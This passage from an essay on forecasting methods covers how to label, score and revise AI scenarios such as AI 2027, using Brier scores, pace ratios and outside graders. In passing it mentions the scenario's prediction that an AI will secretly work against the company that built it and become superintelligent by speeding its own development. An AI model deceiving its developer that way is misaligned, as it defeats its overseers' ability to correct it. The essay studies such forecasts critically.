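A second worry is that a number could make a guess look like a measurement, as "55 to 80 percent" might if nobody knows whether China would accept a deal. The worry is fair, but if the author leaves the figure out, readers will supply their own. The IPCC's separate confidence rating helps because an author can write "perhaps 30 percent, very low confidence, based on conversations with a few experts". An author who has no view can say so. Where authors disagree, they can print each person's estimate, as the AI Futures Project did when it compared the main plans.

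Words with fixed ranges avoid some false precision, but readers don't always interpret them within those ranges. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that members of the public read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to even odds than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers next to the words reduced the problem. A scenario's notes should therefore include the range every time such a word appears, as in "likely (55–80 percent)", even though it looks fussy.

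A step can be both predicted and recommended, in which case it can have two labels. Often, though, a step is hard to label because it combines several things. Splitting the compute declarations into what governments do and what inspectors then find removes most of the difficulty.

Authors who recommend a step also have a motive to overestimate the chance that it will be taken, or at least the chance that it would work. People who did not help write the recommendation could supply the probabilities for the predicted steps. Intelligence agencies and the IPCC both have outsiders or other offices review drafts, and a small non-profit could ask a few forecasters to fill in the probability column of a table without seeing the authors' figures.

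The four labels still don't show whether the authors welcome a predicted step. For example, they predict the gap between the American dividend and everyone else's, but regret it. Authors could easily add "we would prefer otherwise" to the few steps where this matters.

The hardest objection to answer is that labels could make a weak scenario look rigorous. Hamamoto reports an objection from Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, that telling a plan as a story fixes its assumptions in place and may make it seem more coherent than it is. A neat table could have the same effect. An author can honestly label every step they list and still leave the most important one unstated, as happened with the Consortium's good judgment. Someone else has to check the story for decisions that have no label, ideally before publication and with permission to be persistent.

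## How can a scenario be checked afterwards?

Suppose somebody in 2030 checks the invented scenario in which a blackout frightens two governments into pausing AI training. They find that computing power grew as the author predicted, but there was no blackout and no pause. Only the growth in computing power should count toward the score, because the author never expected a blackout or a pause.

If the author gave that step a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 90 percent forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. A single score means little, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90 percent events fail to happen about one time in ten. Most scenarios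 give few probabilities, so graders usually count hits and misses or estimate how much earlier or later events happened than the scenario said.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs. Plan A calls its own adoption unlikely, so its forecast of 50 percent growth in 2032 will probably never be tested. It should still define in advance what would count as adoption. Otherwise a partial deal could later be counted as Plan A if it went well and as something else if it went badly.

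If nobody follows a recommendation, critics can judge only the argument for it. But governments often follow part of one. If the United States and China declared their chips without admitting inspectors, observers might learn how honest the declarations were, but not whether inspections work. Partial adoption can also mislead, because some parts of a plan work only together. The exercise in which players limited computing power but kept research secret ended badly. That result counts against Plan A only if Plan A claimed that the limits would work alone.

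Organisers can check a stress test by seeing whether anyone fixed the weakness it found. In *AI 2040*, a crash programme for verification tools fixes the weakness, but no government has paid for such a programme, so the weakness remains in reality. Organisers can check a real fix by running the exercise again with the same attack, and they shouldn't wait for a disaster like Hurricane Katrina to test it.

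### A scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026 as realistically as he could. In *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and graded them. Seven of the nine for 2022 were completely right, as were five of the ten for 2023 and seven of the 16 for 2024. Technical claims seemed to be more accurate than claims about society, and the scenario's predictions of AI capabilities tended to be too low.

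The reader spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Lifland, who was by then Kokotajlo's colleague. Some of the predictions hardly counted as predictions, such as the line "The hype is building", which became a claim about 2022. The reader thought one of the worst misses was the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 as chatbots stopped gaining users so quickly, but a commenter thought this was "completely on the money". When the reader had an AI model without web access mark the predictions for 2022 and 2023, its marks for correctness differed from the reader's by 0.75 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2.

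The average mark for correctness was 1.43 out of 2. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale in an earlier evaluation. The comparison is weak evidence of who was the better forecaster, because Asimov was predicting about 36 years ahead.

### Scoring *AI 2027* by its pace

One aim of *AI 2027* was to make predictions concrete enough for people to judge years later who had been right. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the story's first year with events. For each number, it estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the story, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65. The story takes 32 months, from April 2025 to December 2027, to reach superintelligence. At that speed, reality would take 32 / 0.65 = 49 months, until mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it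 would take somewhat longer, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The table shows some results from that grading and from the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
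| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese models' distance behind the best American ones | About six months | About seven months |
| China starts to merge its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |

When a prediction comes true late, measuring the pace of events against the forecast tells readers more than marking it a hit or a miss. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check after six months, includes a later note that an AI agent had beaten the score predicted for August on a test of computer use, but not until 3 October. A strict grader would call that a miss. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its own forecasts since 2018, but those totals don't show whether the misses were a month late or completely wrong. A pace measure,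 however, can make every failed prediction look like a delay. For example, China's predicted merger of its AI projects may be late or may never happen.

The average also depends on the method of calculation. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions for 2025 were about computing power. Averaging all 15 gave a pace of 75 percent, with a median of 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, because they considered computing power less central to the story, and this gave a lower pace of 58 to 66 percent.

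By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. But the team had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been especially slow. Some of the rise may therefore come from dropping them. The team also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and it couldn't grade several important newer benchmarks because they hadn't existed when it made its predictions. Its biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey it used showed no increase, though the team suspects this was a poor measure.

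The most recent comparison puts reality ahead of *AI 2027* on one measure. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. The lead is uncertain because METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also notes that Anthropic redacted part of METR's report. The estimate covers one measure at one company, so it can be right even if most other things are behind schedule. But this measure matters most for what happens next in the scenario, because the AIs in it become superintelligent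 by speeding up their own development.

The grading so far doesn't test the most disturbing claims. It covers only the part of the forecast up to the end of 2026, which the team warned was much better grounded than the rest. Good predictions about revenue and coding are some evidence that the team understands the industry, but much weaker evidence that an AI will secretly work against the company that built it.

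### A grader with no part in the scenario

People who had no part in *AI 2027* have also graded it. *AI 2027 Tracker One Year of Predictions vs Reality* (2026) lists 53 predictions and rates 27 of them as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four are behind, 13 are "emerging", and nine can't be tested yet. Those first 27 are 51 percent of all the predictions, or 61 percent of the ones that can be tested so far.

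According to the tracker, capabilities have tended to arrive later than in the scenario, and dangers earlier. For example, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, about a year before the story's Agent-2 develops comparable skills. The person who runs the tracker has no connection with the AI Futures Project but uses its grading as one reference point, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

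### Most forecasters expected too little

Grading a scenario on its own doesn't show whether other forecasts were more accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that people would have done well to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

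Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but the best model reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem by about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given that a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

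By this standard *AI 2027* did well, and Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts. It even underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

These misses don't all count as separate evidence against the forecasters, because one wrong judgement about the trend could cause a dozen of them. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and many of Todd's own forecasts assumed something in between. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and they sometimes overestimated progress in AI itself. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. The survey's median forecasts for benchmarks related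 to AI research were mostly close, according to Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress*.

Todd's results complicate the case for having outside forecasters supply a scenario's probabilities. Outsiders have less reason to make the authors' plan look good, but over these 18 months the most respected ones were less accurate than the authors.

### When a scenario changes what it describes

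A forecast can help bring about what it describes, as Moore's law did, and a warning can help prevent it. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed down. In the same post they urged AI companies to pause and governments to negotiate an agreement. If companies took the advice, the forecast's condition would not be met, and nobody could check whether the forecast was right.

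A scenario about an AI race could also encourage one. An American official who finds the race in *AI 2027* convincing might decide to move faster, and so might a Chinese official who learns that Americans expect their lead to be decisive. Either reaction would make the scenario's "race" ending more likely.

At least one AI scenario has had a small effect on its own subject. About a year after Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, OpenAI hired him to its policy team, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that the company had noticed how well the scenario was holding up. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the sequel, *AI 2027*. This is unlikely to have changed the pace of AI much. *AI 2027* may have a larger effect, since its readers include policymakers, but nobody seems to have measured it.

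When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, authors can conveniently claim that their warning prevented it. To make that believable, they would need to point to a particular decision that the warning influenced, such as a law or a cancelled training run, and show that it came before the predicted date. Graders can also check steps in the scenario that the warning was unlikely to affect. For example, a warning about AI takeover probably doesn't change how well models do on a coding test. If those steps happened on time and only the catastrophe didn't, the author's explanation becomes more plausible.

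### Why old versions matter

Anyone who asks whether Kokotajlo's forecast was right has to say which forecast they mean, because the *AI 2027* team's estimates have moved in both directions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows three of the team's forecasters moving towards later dates during 2025, before Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" in early 2026. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would exist before 2029. By November, the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

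The team keeps dated copies of its forecasts, so in November it could check its August model. Even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more that month. If METR's estimate is right, a 4 percent forecast gets a Brier score of (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92, where 0 is the best possible score and 1 is the worst.

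A change log should also explain why an estimate moved. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for automated coding earlier, and AI Futures Project listed the reasons. Some were new measurements that anyone could check. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by a new Anthropic model, now thought AI would need to handle coding tasks about one year long, rather than three, before it could replace programmers. A reader could accept the new measurements but reject this change of judgement.

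Forecasters should also record their errors. The graph that the team published in 2025, which forecast the length of coding tasks that AI can handle, contained a mistake. Progress on METR's measure of that length was only 66 percent as fast as the curve on the graph, but slightly faster than in a forecast from the team's original model. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures, so readers can see how much of the apparent shortfall came from the mistake. When they added a dated line in July saying that 75 percent was now closer, they also left their original 65 percent grade in place.

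In August the team made a less helpful correction when it decided to forecast only how fast technology would allow AI to advance and edited its supplementary materials to match. Anyone scoring the earlier forecasts will need the old wording, because those forecasts were supposed to allow for delays caused by regulation, and the new wording could make such delays look irrelevant.

The team's advice has also changed since *AI 2040* came out, and by August it leaned towards domestic regulation first. Suppose an American government regulates its own companies but still has no deal with China in 2030. Under the July version, that government would have failed to take the plan's most important step, but under the August version it may have made a sensible start.
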